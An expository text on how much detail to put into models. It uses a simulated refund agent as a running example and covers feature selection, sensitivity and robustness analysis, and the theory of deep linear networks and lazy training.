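Suppose that a developer tests the shop's refund agent in $n$ simulated weeks and gives each week a score, the percentage of cases that the agent handled correctly. The developer wants a formula that forecasts the score from features of the week, such as the share of orders with missing records. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the effects of the features are straight lines that add up, that the features are uncorrelated, and that each one is standardised, meaning rescaled so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. Then

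$\text{score} = \text{average} + b\,x + \text{other features} + \text{noise}$

where $x$ is the standardised feature and $b$ is its true effect in points. The noise has a standard deviation of $s$ points, which is how much scores typically vary between weeks with identical features.

1. If the developer leaves the feature out, each forecast misses the amount $bx$. Since the average of $x^2$ is 1, the average squared error from this is $b^2$.
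2. If the developer includes the feature, the formula uses an estimate of $b$, which is the average of $x$ times the score over the $n$ weeks. The noise partly cancels out in this average, but the estimate is still typically wrong by $s/\sqrt{n}$. This adds an average squared error of $s^2/n$ to the forecasts.
3. Including the feature therefore improves the forecasts only if $b^2$ is greater than $s^2/n$, or in other words if the effect is larger than $s/\sqrt{n}$.

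With noise of 6 points and 9 simulated weeks, the added squared error is 6²/9 = 4, so the developer should include a feature only if its effect is more than 2 points. Halving that threshold to 1 point takes four times as much data, or 36 weeks, which lowers the added squared error to 1.

| True effect | Squared error if left out | Squared error if included, 9 weeks | Squared error if included, 36 weeks | Better choice |
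|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | Leave out in both cases |
| 1.5 points | 2.25 | 4 | 1 | Include only with 36 weeks |
| 3 points | 9 | 4 | 1 | Include in both cases |

These errors add up across features. If five features each have a true effect of 1 point, leaving out all five adds 5 to the squared error, but estimating all five from 9 weeks adds 20. The model with the five features is more realistic by Orzack and Sober's definition, since each feature affects the score, but it gives worse forecasts.

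In practice the developer has only an estimate of the true effect, and noise makes the square of that estimate too large by $s^2/n$ on average. To allow for this, the developer can require the squared estimate to be more than twice $s^2/n$. With 9 weeks, that means an estimated effect of more than about 2.8 points. A developer who has good evidence from elsewhere that a feature matters can reasonably accept a smaller estimate.

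The rule is based on average forecasting error, so it can be wrong for other purposes. Suppose the order database fails in one week out of 100, and the agent's score drops by 20 points when it does. Because failures are so rare, the standardised effect is just under 2 points, so a developer following the rule with 9 weeks of data would leave failures out. The developer probably wouldn't see one in that time. But a model meant to show how badly the agent can behave should include database failures.

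The rule can also mislead someone who wants an explanation, because real features are often correlated. Dubova and colleagues describe an analysis of whether LEGO sets for older children cost more. The analysis found that they cost more, the same or less, depending on whether the model included features such as the number and weight of the pieces. When a modeller leaves out a feature, any correlated feature still in the model appears to have some of the missing feature's effect. The model may still forecast well, but it will misrepresent the causes.

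### Models with more parameters than data

Large neural networks can forecast well despite having a huge number of parameters. This seems to contradict the rule, and for a long time the conventional view was that such models must forecast badly. Dubova and colleagues discuss a pattern called double descent, in which forecasting error first rises as a model gets more parameters and then falls again.

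In one illustration, researchers fitted four equations to noisy data from a cubic curve, whose equation has powers up to $x^3$. The four had powers up to 1, 3, 20 and 1,000. The first, a straight line, was too simple, and the equation with powers up to 20 followed the noise and gave bad forecasts. The cubic equation had a low error, as expected, but so did the equation with powers up to 1,000.

Adding features can make forecasts more accurate even after a model has enough of them to fit its data exactly. A model with more parameters than data points can fit the data in infinitely many ways, and many fitting procedures produce a solution in which every feature has a small effect. Suppose the developer has one simulated week, whose score is 6 points above average by chance. A model with one feature that is always +1 or −1 has to give that feature an effect of 6 points, so all its later forecasts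 are wrong by 6 points. A model with 100 such features can fit the same week by giving each an effect of 0.06 points. In a new week, the features have a new random mix of signs, so their effects mostly cancel out and the forecast is typically wrong by only 0.6 points.

So the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much harm noise will do. The $s^2/n$ calculation is still correct for a modeller who has fewer features than runs and estimates each effect without shrinking it towards zero. A procedure that keeps the coefficients small also restricts the model, even if nobody intended it to, and this can make the model underestimate a real effect. If the extra 6 points had been the real effect of one feature, the model with 100 features would have given that feature only 0.06 points and spread the rest over the other 99.

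For the same reason, a very large model may forecast well without showing which features matter. Dubova and colleagues also say it is an open question how well such models work in entirely new settings. Someone modelling deployment often needs to know this.

A modeller can also use a network that somebody else has trained. A language model that plays a customer has billions of weights, but those weights add nothing to $s^2/n$ if the developer doesn't adjust them to the 9 test weeks. The simulated customers can still be wrong in a consistent way, like the ones in Chen's study who resisted too little, and more test weeks won't correct that.

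With enough data, it can make sense to start with a complex model and simplify it afterwards. Dubova and colleagues describe psychologists who fitted a complex machine learning model to about 40 million moral decisions from an online experiment, then used it to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. With that many runs, the threshold in the refund example would be about a thousandth of a point, so estimation error would give little reason to leave anything out. The psychologists still wanted a simple model so that they could understand the decisions.

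### No simplified test world is best for everything

When a developer tests an agent in a simulation, much of the computing can go into the world around the agent. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) investigates how far a tester can simplify that world without changing anything the agent could notice. An agent only takes actions and receives outcomes, so no agent, however intelligent, can distinguish two worlds that give the same probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions. The tester can therefore use whichever world is more convenient. For example, a test of a simple robot doesn't need to simulate the quantum physics of the whole planet.

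Rosas and colleagues show that the most convenient world depends on what the tester wants to do with it. They measure a world's size by its number of states, the different situations the simulation has to track. For example, a simulated customer who is either patient or impatient and has one of three favourite colours requires six states. If the colour never affects what the customer writes, the tester can merge the states that differ only in colour, which leaves two.

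Merging equivalent states doesn't always produce the smallest possible world. Rosas and colleagues show that a tester can always reach the minimum by allowing the "probabilities" of states to be negative, while the probabilities of outcomes remain normal. The tester can still calculate how likely each outcome is, but can no longer follow a sequence of events inside the world, because a computer can't pick a state with a probability of −0.2.

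A tester who wants to know what the agent could learn needs a different world, one that tracks only what the agent could know. Suppose a patient customer answers a question completely 80 per cent of the time, and an impatient one 40 per cent. The agent can't observe the customer's mood. After ten questions, its only evidence of the mood is the number of complete answers, from 0 to 10. The tester's world therefore needs eleven states by then, even though two are enough to simulate the customer. Rosas and colleagues prove that grouping histories that lead to the same predictions, as this example does, gives the smallest world an agent could keep track of in real time.

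After a test goes wrong, the tester may want to work backwards to the cause. For example, if only two of the ten answers were complete, the customer was almost certainly impatient. The tester can run some worlds in reverse, but only if the agent's other actions add no information about the previous state once the tester knows the next state and the action in between. In other worlds, the tester can still use the full record to calculate how likely each earlier state was. But a world built from these backward probabilities may not produce the right outcomes when it runs forwards, so the tester may need a separate world to run the test.

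All these results assume that the simplified world reproduces the original probabilities exactly. A shop testing its refund agent has only estimates of how customers behave, and it would probably accept a slightly less accurate world that was much cheaper to run. Rosas and colleagues leave such approximate worlds to future research.

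## Choosing features and testing the ones left out

A shop that accepts a slightly inaccurate test world still has to decide which inaccuracies to accept. The modeller can work through the candidate features in this order:

1. Write down the question and the smallest change in the answer that would matter. To plan staffing, the shop's manager might need to know what share of refund requests the service agent will hand to a person, to within 2 percentage points.
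2. List the features that could affect the answer, using records, complaints and the opinions of people who know the system.
3. Build a version that includes some of them.
4. Add or remove features and see how the answer changes.
5. Check the resulting version against its own doubtful assumptions and against evidence.
6. Stop when the remaining features no longer change the answer enough to matter.

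The third step leaves open how many features the first version should have, and modellers disagree about this.

### Starting simple or starting full

Many modellers start with the simplest version they can think of and add a feature only when they have to. This approach is called KISS, after the industry slogan "Keep it simple, stupid". Zellner (2009) changes the slogan in his title, *Keep it sophisticatedly simple*, because, he points out, some simple models are stupid.

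Edmonds and Moss (2005), in *From KISS to KIDS*, propose the opposite for simulations of societies, which they call KIDS ("Keep it descriptive, stupid"). The modeller starts with the model that corresponds most straightforwardly to the target, drawing on the widest possible range of evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion. They then simplify only if the model and the evidence justify it.

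Their example is a simulation of household water use in which people influence one another. Barthélémy, in *Scenarios of Water Demand Forecast*, describes a closely related model for England and Wales, where simple forecasts had a poor record. Planners built England's largest reservoir, Kielder, for a rise in demand that never came. Equations that closely fitted water use from 1960 to 1980 gave poor forecasts for the 1980s, and the best fits tended to give the worst forecasts. Barthélémy thinks this is probably because such equations leave out behaviour and interaction between households.

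In Barthélémy's model, households sit on a grid. Each owns certain appliances and uses them with a certain frequency and volume. Total water demand is frequency times volume, added up over all the appliances that households own. A household can keep its own habits, copy its neighbours or follow advice from a public authority. It can copy only what it can see, such as a neighbour watering the lawn. From the second month of a drought, the authority recommends using less water, with larger cuts as the soil gets drier.

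Some of this comes from evidence that a KISS modeller would probably not have used. During the 1995 drought, households cut their water use when officials asked them to. Some went back to normal when they learned that the officials hadn't followed the proper procedure, then cut their use again after a legitimate request. The model therefore has a separate authority, and households differ in how much weight they give to its advice.

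Across four scenarios up to 2025, simulated demand fell by between 20 and 50 per cent, and new appliances seemed to be the main cause. But starting with so much detail also caused problems. Households see only neighbours in their own row or column, a rule that Barthélémy admits has no real-world justification. In one run, demand fluctuated rapidly as households copied one another, until power showers came on the market. Barthélémy says this could be a flaw in the simulated processes, which would have been easier to check in a model with fewer parts.

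KIDS also requires the modeller to take out features that turn out not to affect the results. If new appliances explain most of the fall in demand, the next test is to remove the neighbours from the model and see whether the forecasts change.

Starting with a fully detailed model is easier for an AI system than for a society. Nobody can run a copy of England's households, so even the most detailed simulation of them contains only what the modeller thought to include. The shop's developer can start with the actual service agent, including features nobody has noticed, and then remove features from it. The customers are harder to model because the developer has only records of them.

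### Moving between a toy and the real system

A researcher can also start at both ends and try to connect them. Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, recommends this for research on neural networks. Liu trained as a physicist, and physicists simplify only their models, because nature fixes the data. People who study neural networks can also choose the data, so they can simplify the network and the data separately. This gives four combinations:

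| | Simple network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple data** | Much of the theory of machine learning, where proofs need strong assumptions | Controlled tasks given to real language models |
| **Complex data** | Tests of whether the data have some structure, such as a symmetry | Most current AI |

Liu counts a setup as a toy model if the network, the data, or both are simple. Which to simplify depends on the goal. For example, someone who wants an exact equation for how a network learns should simplify both. Someone who wants to know whether a set of images has a certain symmetry can train a network with that symmetry built in. If the network fits the images well, the images probably have the symmetry too.

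A common criticism of toy models is that what works in them may not work in a real system, or may work for a different reason. Liu's answer is to interpolate between the toy and the real system by building a series of versions that differ by one feature at a time. If the real system behaves differently from a toy that the researcher fully understands, the behaviour must change somewhere along the series, and the researcher can study the versions on either side of the change.

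One of Liu's students was studying a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The model showed an intriguing behaviour on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The student built a toy version with a simple network and points on a plane instead of photographs. The behaviour appeared there too, but nobody could tell whether it had the same cause, and the measure used in the toy didn't carry over to the original model.

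The student had changed the network and the data at the same time. Liu suggested keeping the complex network and training it on ten images, one typical of each class. If the behaviour still appears, it doesn't depend on thousands of varied photographs. If it disappears, the researcher can add images until it returns. Liu doesn't report how the experiment turned out, so the example illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works.

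In another project, a large network behaved strangely on real data. A student made a simple dataset to reproduce the behaviour, but the network behaved differently on it, and making the dataset more complicated didn't help. The group then realised that they could instead start with the real data and simplify it by adjusting a parameter.

### When two features matter only together

Changing one feature at a time can fail if features interact. Suppose the shop's developer wants to know how many refunds the service agent will wrongly approve each week. The developer considers two features. Refused customers may come back and ask again, and the agent may forget earlier conversations. These are the invented results of all four simulations:

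| Wrong refunds per week | Agent remembers | Agent forgets |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers ask once** | 10 | 10 |
| **Refused customers ask again** | 10 | 30 |

Customers can keep trying until they succeed only if the agent forgets them and they come back. An agent that remembers a customer will refuse them again, and forgetting does no harm if nobody returns.

A developer who follows KISS starts with a simple model that predicts 10 wrong refunds a week. Adding either customers who ask again or forgetfulness on its own leaves the number at 10, so the developer concludes that neither feature matters and leaves both out. The real shop then makes 30 wrong refunds a week. A developer who starts with both features sees the number fall from 30 to 10 when either one is removed, and keeps both.

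Liu's method would detect the change, because each version keeps the features added before it. But it could mislead the developer about the cause. If the developer adds customers who ask again and then adds forgetfulness, the number jumps at the second step, and the developer may attribute the jump to forgetfulness alone. Adding them in the opposite order would lead the developer to attribute it to the customers instead. After finding a jump, the developer should therefore remove the earlier features one at a time.

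Testing features by removing them one at a time can also miss features that matter. Suppose the agent hands 30 cases a week to a person if order records are incomplete, if customers' photos are blurred, or both, and only 10 if neither is true. When both problems are present, removing either one from the model leaves the number at 30, so neither seems to matter. A developer who therefore removes both gets the wrong answer. A developer who removes one and then tests the other again will keep the second, which is enough to forecast handovers under current conditions. But the forecast will be wrong if the shop fixes the problem that stayed in the model, because the other will still cause handovers.

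It is therefore worth testing each feature twice, by adding it alone to the empty version of the model and by removing it alone from the full version. With 10 features, this takes 22 runs, including one each for the empty and full versions, while testing every combination takes 1,024. The shorter test can miss features that matter only in other combinations, so the developer should also try any pairs that could plausibly work together.

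### Sensitivity analysis

Global sensitivity analysis accounts for interactions between features by varying all of them at once. The modeller gives each feature a range of possible values, runs the model for many combinations, and calculates how much of the variation in the output comes from each feature. The usual measure of variation is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

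For the wrong refunds, suppose that each of the two features is present half the time, independently of the other.

1. The four results, 10, 10, 10 and 30, have an average of 15. Their squared distances from it are 25, 25, 25 and 225, so the variance is 75.
2. If customers ask once, the average is 10. If they ask again, it is 20. These two averages are each 5 away from 15, so their variance is 25. The customers' "first-order index" is 25/75, or 1/3.
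3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for the agent's forgetfulness.
4. The remaining 1/3 of the variance comes from the interaction between the two.
5. A feature's "total-order index" adds up its own share and all the interactions it takes part in. For each of these features, it is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

In general, if $y$ is the output and $x_i$ is one of several independent features,

$S_i = \frac{V[E(y \mid x_i)]}{V(y)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_i = \frac{E[V(y \mid x_{\sim i})]}{V(y)}$

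where $S_i$ is the first-order index, $T_i$ is the total-order index, $E$ is an average, $V$ is a variance and $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all the features except $x_i$.

A modeller who wants to leave out a feature should check its total-order index. Suppose customers write in French or English, the agent's instructions are in either language, and the agent makes 10 errors if the languages match and 30 if they don't. If each language is equally likely, the agent averages 20 errors whichever language the customers use, so the customers' language has a first-order index of 0. Its total-order index is 1, because a modeller who knows only the language of the instructions can't tell whether the agent will make 10 errors or 30. In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) count a feature as influential if its total-order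 index is above 0.05, a common threshold.

The method can take a lot of computing time. Puy and colleagues start with pairs of random settings and run the model at both settings in each pair. They then swap one feature's value between the two settings and run both again, doing this separately for each feature. With 10 features, that makes 22 runs per pair, so 1,000 pairs would take about 15 days at a minute per run. If a single run takes days, the analysis isn't feasible. Puy and colleagues suspect that detailed models look accurate partly because their size makes it hard to show that they aren't.

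The indices also depend on the ranges the modeller chooses. If the developer assumes that the agent always remembers, the index for customers who ask again is 0. A feature that isn't in the model has no index, so to test it the modeller has to add it with a switch that turns it on in some runs and off in others. When modellers disagree about how to represent something, a switch can also choose between the rival equations.

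### Robustness analysis

Some assumptions are too basic to turn on and off with a switch, so the modeller has to build another model to test them. In robustness analysis, the modeller builds several models that share a central idea but differ in their doubtful assumptions, and checks whether they all give the same result. The coin model of the online marketplace, for example, assumes that agents place either single or double orders and that prices rise in a straight line with demand. The economist could build versions with triple orders, a curved price response or daily decisions. If prices jump together in every version where the agents share a coin, and in none where they don't, the result doesn't depend on those assumptions.

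Sometimes algebra can do this job. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* gives an example from the geneticist Motoo Kimura about mutations that neither help nor harm an organism. In a population of $N$ organisms with two copies of each gene, $2Nu$ such mutations appear in a gene every generation, where $u$ is the mutation rate per copy. Each has a chance of $1/(2N)$ of eventually spreading to the whole population. The number that spread per generation is therefore

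$2Nu \times \frac{1}{2N} = u$

The population size cancels out, so a modeller can leave it out of this calculation. The derivation assumes that the mutations have no effect, which is hardly ever exactly true. But the false assumption is harmless when geneticists use the result as a baseline and treat a departure from it as a sign of natural selection.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they could all share an error. Every version of the marketplace might assume that sellers hold no stock. If real sellers keep a month's supply, they might meet a week of double orders without raising prices, and all the versions would be wrong. Adding more versions with the same assumption wouldn't reveal the error. A developer might also test the refund agent on customers played by five different language models and get the same approval rate from all five. If these simulated customers all give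 in too easily, as Chen's did, the developer will find out only by comparing them with real customers.

*Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* rightly says that agreement among several models confirms a result only indirectly or partly, and only if the modeller can "discharge" the models' assumptions, for instance by showing that they are irrelevant to the hypothesis. In the marketplace example, the economist would have to add stock to at least one version of the model or check that the sellers don't hold any.

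A modeller can also do robustness analysis on a single detailed model. *Theory for and from agent-based modelling* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2024) describes how to simplify such a model systematically to separate the parts that matter from accidents of how the modeller represented things. It also discusses a proposal to fit a statistical surrogate to the detailed model, then simplify the surrogate until it no longer explains the results.

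### Matching several patterns

All these tests compare models with one another, so the modeller also needs evidence from the target. Pattern-oriented modelling requires one model to reproduce several patterns in the real system at the same time. An earlier example had three models of the refund agent: a table of how often it gave each answer, a copy of the agent connected to complete order records, and a program with three rules. Assume that the program reads the real records and hands a case over when it can't find the order. Each model can then face three patterns from the shop's history:

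| Pattern | Table | Copy | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% approved, 30% refused, 10% handed over | Yes | No, too few handovers | Yes |
| Fewer approvals after a shorter refund period | No | Yes | Yes |
| More handovers in weeks with incomplete records | No | No | Yes |

The first pattern alone can't distinguish the table from the three rules. The modeller can also see from the failures what to add. For example, the copy needs incomplete records, but nothing in the table of patterns suggests that any model needs rude customers.

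Suppose each of six features can be in or out of a model, giving 64 versions, and each wrong version has a 1 in 4 chance of matching any given pattern. Testing against one pattern leaves about 16 wrong versions. Testing against three leaves about one, but only if the patterns are independent. Weekly and monthly refund totals are nearly the same pattern, so matching both is only slightly stronger evidence than matching one.

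The patterns also need to be hard to match by accident. Barthélémy checked that changes in simulated water demand, like real consumption data, don't follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), but a great many wrong models would pass that test.

Grimm and colleagues recommend matching patterns in both individual behaviour and the whole system. In the marketplace, these would include how often each agent stocks up and how prices move. A modeller can then test different theories of how agents decide by seeing which reproduces the patterns. Grimm and colleagues say that modellers rarely do this, and they report a worry that it would teach less than people hope, because each theory is tested together with many other assumptions. A model with the right theory of decisions might still fail because its assumptions about prices are wrong.

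### When more detail gives a vaguer answer

Even a feature that belongs in the model can make its output less certain. Suppose a developer can predict next month's refund requests to within about 10 per cent. A more detailed model calculates them as the number of customers, times the share who are dissatisfied, times the share of dissatisfied customers who complain. If each of these three is uncertain by 10 per cent, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by about 17 per cent. But if the developer could only predict the requests directly to within 30 per cent, the detailed model would be an improvement.

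Puy and colleagues argue that the first outcome is more usual for models that nobody can check against data. They measure a model's "effective dimensions" with two numbers, the number of influential features and the largest number of features that must be considered together to account for 99 per cent of the variance. The wrong-refund example has two influential features, and because their separate effects account for only two thirds of the variance, the second number is also two. In a test with more than two million artificial models, the output tended to become more uncertain as they added features and interactions. Adding features without adding higher-order interactions didn't necessarily widen the range.

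One of Puy and colleagues' real examples is a model of radioactive material leaking from a waste store into a surrounding buffer, then into the ground and finally into drinking water. The number of influential features rises from one to two, then five, then six along the way, and the uncertainty grows at every stage, most when the material enters the ground. They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose that reaches people, which is what regulators in the United States usually limit.

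Puy and colleagues also compared three models of COVID-19. The simplest included immunity that wears off, the next added vaccination, and the most detailed added different vaccination strategies. The first two were about equally uncertain, and the third was more uncertain, especially later in the epidemic. They favour the second model for studying the effects of vaccination, because the extra detail in the third doesn't make the best course of action any clearer. They favour the first for someone who only wants to know how infections might develop.

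A narrow range can also be misleading, as another of their examples shows. To estimate how much water farmers need for irrigation, modellers first calculate how much water a reference crop loses to the air. There are about 50 equations for this, and the results of two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When Puy and colleagues chose between those two at random, the final estimate became much more uncertain than with either equation alone. The simpler models gave narrower ranges only because they left out the disagreement between the equations.

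In an article for The Conversation, Puy writes that the burden of proof now lies with modellers who say that more detail gives more accurate estimates. This is reasonable if nobody can test the estimates. But the irrigation example shows that anyone who simplifies a model by picking one side of an unsettled question has a similar burden. A modeller can meet both burdens by reporting how the range of estimates changes each time they add or remove a feature.

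### A rule for stopping

In *Simple or complicated agent-based models?*, Sun, Lorscheid and colleagues advise modellers to make a model as simple as possible but as complicated as necessary to answer research questions set in advance. They suggest building it in steps, from modules, and comparing it with several patterns. They also warn about "mid-level" models that mix stylised parts with parts based on data. For example, the marketplace's operator might combine the real order histories of 500 agents with an invented rule for prices. The forecasts would look as well supported as the order histories, even though they depended on the invented rule.

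To turn this advice into a rule, the modeller needs the tolerance from the first step of the procedure, which for the shop's staffing plan was 2 percentage points. The modeller can stop when all of these are true:

- The model reproduces the patterns that matter for the question.
- Removing any one feature breaks a pattern or changes the answer by more than 2 points.
- Adding any feature from the list, alone or with another that could plausibly interact with it, changes the answer by less than 2 points.

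Sometimes a feature fails the last test but the modeller has no data on it. The shop might not know how many refused customers will ask again under a new policy. The modeller can run the model with the lowest and highest plausible numbers. Suppose the agent gets 1,000 requests a month and hands over 100 of them at one extreme and 160 at the other. If one employee can handle 200 cases a month, the manager needs one person either way, and the modeller can stop. If an employee can handle only 120, the manager needs either one person or two, and the next step is to count how many customers ask again.

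## Modelling how a network is trained

A researcher who models training faces the same kind of choices as the shop's manager, but about different features. A real network has nonlinear units, thousands of units per layer, training steps of finite size, and perhaps billions of weights that all change at once. Theorists have removed each of these features to get equations they can solve, and in several cases there is good evidence of what the simplified model misses.

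### Removing the nonlinearities

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and then applies a nonlinear function to each sum. One common function, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear function, so its layers together can compute only what a single linear layer could, and it can't represent some simple patterns. In the earlier example of an agent that made 10 errors if two languages matched and 30 if they didn't, a linear network can do no better than predict 20 every time.

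Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a deep linear network with two layers of weights changes during training. They split the task into components using the singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a table of correlations. Each component links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs with some strength $s$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the components, the components don't interfere and we can follow each one separately.

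1. The component passes through one weight in each layer, $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the network's version of it has strength $a = w_1 w_2$. Training reduces the squared error, $(s-a)^2$.
2. Each weight changes in proportion to the error times the other weight:

$T\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s-a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T\frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s-a)$

Here $t$ counts passes through the data and $T$ is 1 divided by the learning rate.

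3. The product of the weights therefore changes according to

$T\frac{da}{dt} = (w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s-a)$

4. The difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ never changes, so two weights that start small stay nearly equal as they grow. That makes $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ about $2a$, which gives

$T\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$

5. Solving this equation shows that a component that starts at $a_0$ reaches half its full strength at

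$t = \frac{T}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$

The growth rate depends on $a$ itself, so a component hardly changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off. With $a_0 = 0.01$, a component of strength 4 reaches half its final value at about $0.75T$, and one of strength 1 at about $2.3T$. If the learning rate is 0.001, these times are about 750 and 2,300 passes through the data.

Suppose a network learns the properties of three animals and three plants, with a separate input for each. The animals share five properties, such as breathing, and the plants share five others. Each of the six also has one property of its own, such as singing for the canary. This task has two components of strength 4, one for each group, and four of strength 1 that distinguish the members within a group. At time $T$, the group components have reached 88 per cent of their strength and the others only 7 per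 cent. The network then scores the canary at 0.34 for singing, where the right answer is 1, and the salmon at 0.27, where it is 0. The salmon gets this score because one of the three animals sings and the network's outputs for all three are still nearly the same. With more training, the salmon's score falls back to 0.

*Neural networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks reproduce much of what psychologists have observed in children learning concepts, including the progression from broad to fine distinctions and illusions such as the idea that salmon can sing.

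This order comes from having two layers that multiply each other. With a single layer of weights, the equation is $T\,da/dt = s - a$, and every component gets halfway at about $0.7T$, however strong it is. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth alone affects learning.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with real training runs on 32 items whose properties followed a family tree. Linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, as did networks with a nonlinear function called tanh, with some delay. The tanh result is weaker evidence than it looks, because tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs, so these networks start out nearly linear. Saxe and colleagues say that the match probably depends on the problem and that their solutions shouldn't stay accurate once the nonlinearity takes effect.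 Simon and colleagues report that researchers have since often seen nonlinear networks learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

The linear model has also been useful for choosing a network's starting weights. The usual random weights keep a signal at about the same length on average, but Saxe and colleagues showed that over many layers these weights greatly amplify signals in a few directions and almost erase the rest. If each layer's starting weights instead form a random rotation or reflection, a signal keeps its length whatever its direction. Linear networks that started this way needed no more training steps as they got deeper, while those with the usual weights did. The same starting weights also helped preserve signals through 100 layers in tanh networks when the weights' overall size was set to one critical value.

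*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) later gave exact results for any width and depth, with randomness included, and found in experiments that they were relevant to nonlinear networks. *Post-Workshop Report on Science meets Engineering in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2019 workshop where a main conclusion was that most of the interesting phenomena already appear in very simple models, even linear ones. The report also gives a limitation, which is that linear models with many inputs respond only to averages and correlations in the data. This is why a linear network learns nothing useful in the language example.

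### Linearizing in the weights

Theorists can also keep the nonlinear function and simplify how the output depends on the weights. In the equation $T\,da/dt = (w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s-a)$, the factor $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ measures how strongly the output responds to training. It grows as the weights grow. Linearizing in the weights means holding this response at its starting value. For a network $f$ with input $x$, weights $\theta$ and starting weights $\theta_0$, the linearized version is

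$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$

Training now depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel:

$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$

The kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. If the output for $x'$ is too low by $e$, one step on $x'$ with learning rate $\eta$ raises the output for $x$ by $\eta e K(x,x')$. For instance, training on a complaint about a broken cup might change the response to a complaint about a broken plate a lot and the response to one about a late parcel hardly at all.

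Since the kernel stays fixed, training reduces to a form of linear regression, and theorists can calculate the final network without training it. Simon and colleagues report that they can accurately predict its average error on new data, and that the calculations reproduce double descent and scaling laws. They also show how a network's architecture makes some functions easier to learn than others. Recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model, which adjusts a network that has already had most of its training, is close to linear in this sense.

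But the linearization can be badly wrong. These are the times at which components of strength 4 and 1 get halfway in versions of the small network above:

| Version | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, starting from 0.01 | 0.75T | 2.3T |
| The same network, linearized | 34T | 34T |
| Two layers, starting from 100, with the starting output subtracted | 0.003T | 0.003T |

When the network starts from 0.01, each weight has to grow from 0.1 to 2 to learn the stronger component. The response to training becomes 400 times as large, so a linearized model, which holds the response fixed, predicts learning that is far too slow. It also fails to reproduce the order in which the components appear. When the network starts from 100, each weight only has to grow from 10 to about 10.2. The response changes by 4 per cent, so the linearized model is almost exact, and the real network learns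 both components at the same speed, as the model predicts.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called the second kind of behaviour "lazy training", because the weights barely move while the loss falls. Other researchers had found it in networks with very many weights. Chizat and colleagues showed that the cause is the scale of the output, and that almost any model can become lazy. For a squared error, they give a condition that is enough to make training lazy:

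$\text{starting error} \times \frac{\text{size of second derivative}}{(\text{size of first derivative})^2} \ll 1$

The derivatives are of the output with respect to the weights. For the component of strength 4, the left side is about 200 when the network starts from 0.01 and 0.02 when it starts from 100.

A lazy network does not learn features. Its hidden units respond to each input almost as they did before training, when their weights were random, and training only finds a good way to combine those responses. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the hidden units instead come to respond to patterns that matter for the task.

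Simon and colleagues demonstrate the difference by repeating one of Chizat's experiments with a "teacher" network and a "student" network. The teacher has three hidden units, each of which responds to one direction in a plane. The student has 200 hidden units and is trained to give the same outputs. They train the student twice, changing only a number that multiplies its output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions, so it has learned how the teacher works. With a multiplier of 30, each change in the weights affects the output 300 times as much, so the student can reduce its loss while its weights barely move, and they still point in all directions at the end.

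Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training could explain the success of practical networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, two ordinary networks classified 89.7 and 91.0 per cent of new images correctly. Lazy versions of the same architectures scored 61.7 and 56.7 per cent, less than older methods that learn no features, which scored 82.3 and 84.2. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of features, because the lazy networks didn't fit their training images well either. Chizat and colleagues leave open whether a better design could close the gap, and cite a purpose-built linearized network that reached 77.4 per cent. Even so, a modeller who wants to know why ordinary networks classify photographs well shouldn't assume that those networks are lazy.

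### Two kinds of infinite width

Infinitely wide layers simplify the mathematics because a theorist can describe the whole population of units and ignore individual ones. This resembles the marketplace, where total demand hardly varied as long as the agents chose independently. But theorists have to shrink each unit's contribution as they add units to keep the output from growing without limit, and the result depends on how fast they shrink it.

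Suppose a layer has 10,000 units and its output has to change by 1. If the theorist multiplies each unit's contribution by one over the square root of the width, or 0.01, each unit needs to change by only 0.01. As the width grows, the change each unit needs shrinks towards zero and the network becomes lazy. If the multiplier is one over the width, or 0.0001, each unit has to change by 1 however wide the layer is, so the network can still learn features. Simon and colleagues report that theorists studied the lazy limit first and that it is now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

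A paper that assumes infinite width therefore has to specify which limit it means. Depth raises a similar question. Theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root. The two limits give different solutions in realistic networks, and nobody yet knows which is more important.

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, put back what the lazy limit loses in another way. They call strictly infinite width a poor model of deep networks, partly because its result doesn't depend on details of the learning algorithm, whereas real results do. So they treat a real network of width $n$ as an infinite one plus corrections:

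$\text{real network} = \text{infinite network} + \frac{\text{first correction}}{n} + \frac{\text{second correction}}{n^2} + \dots$

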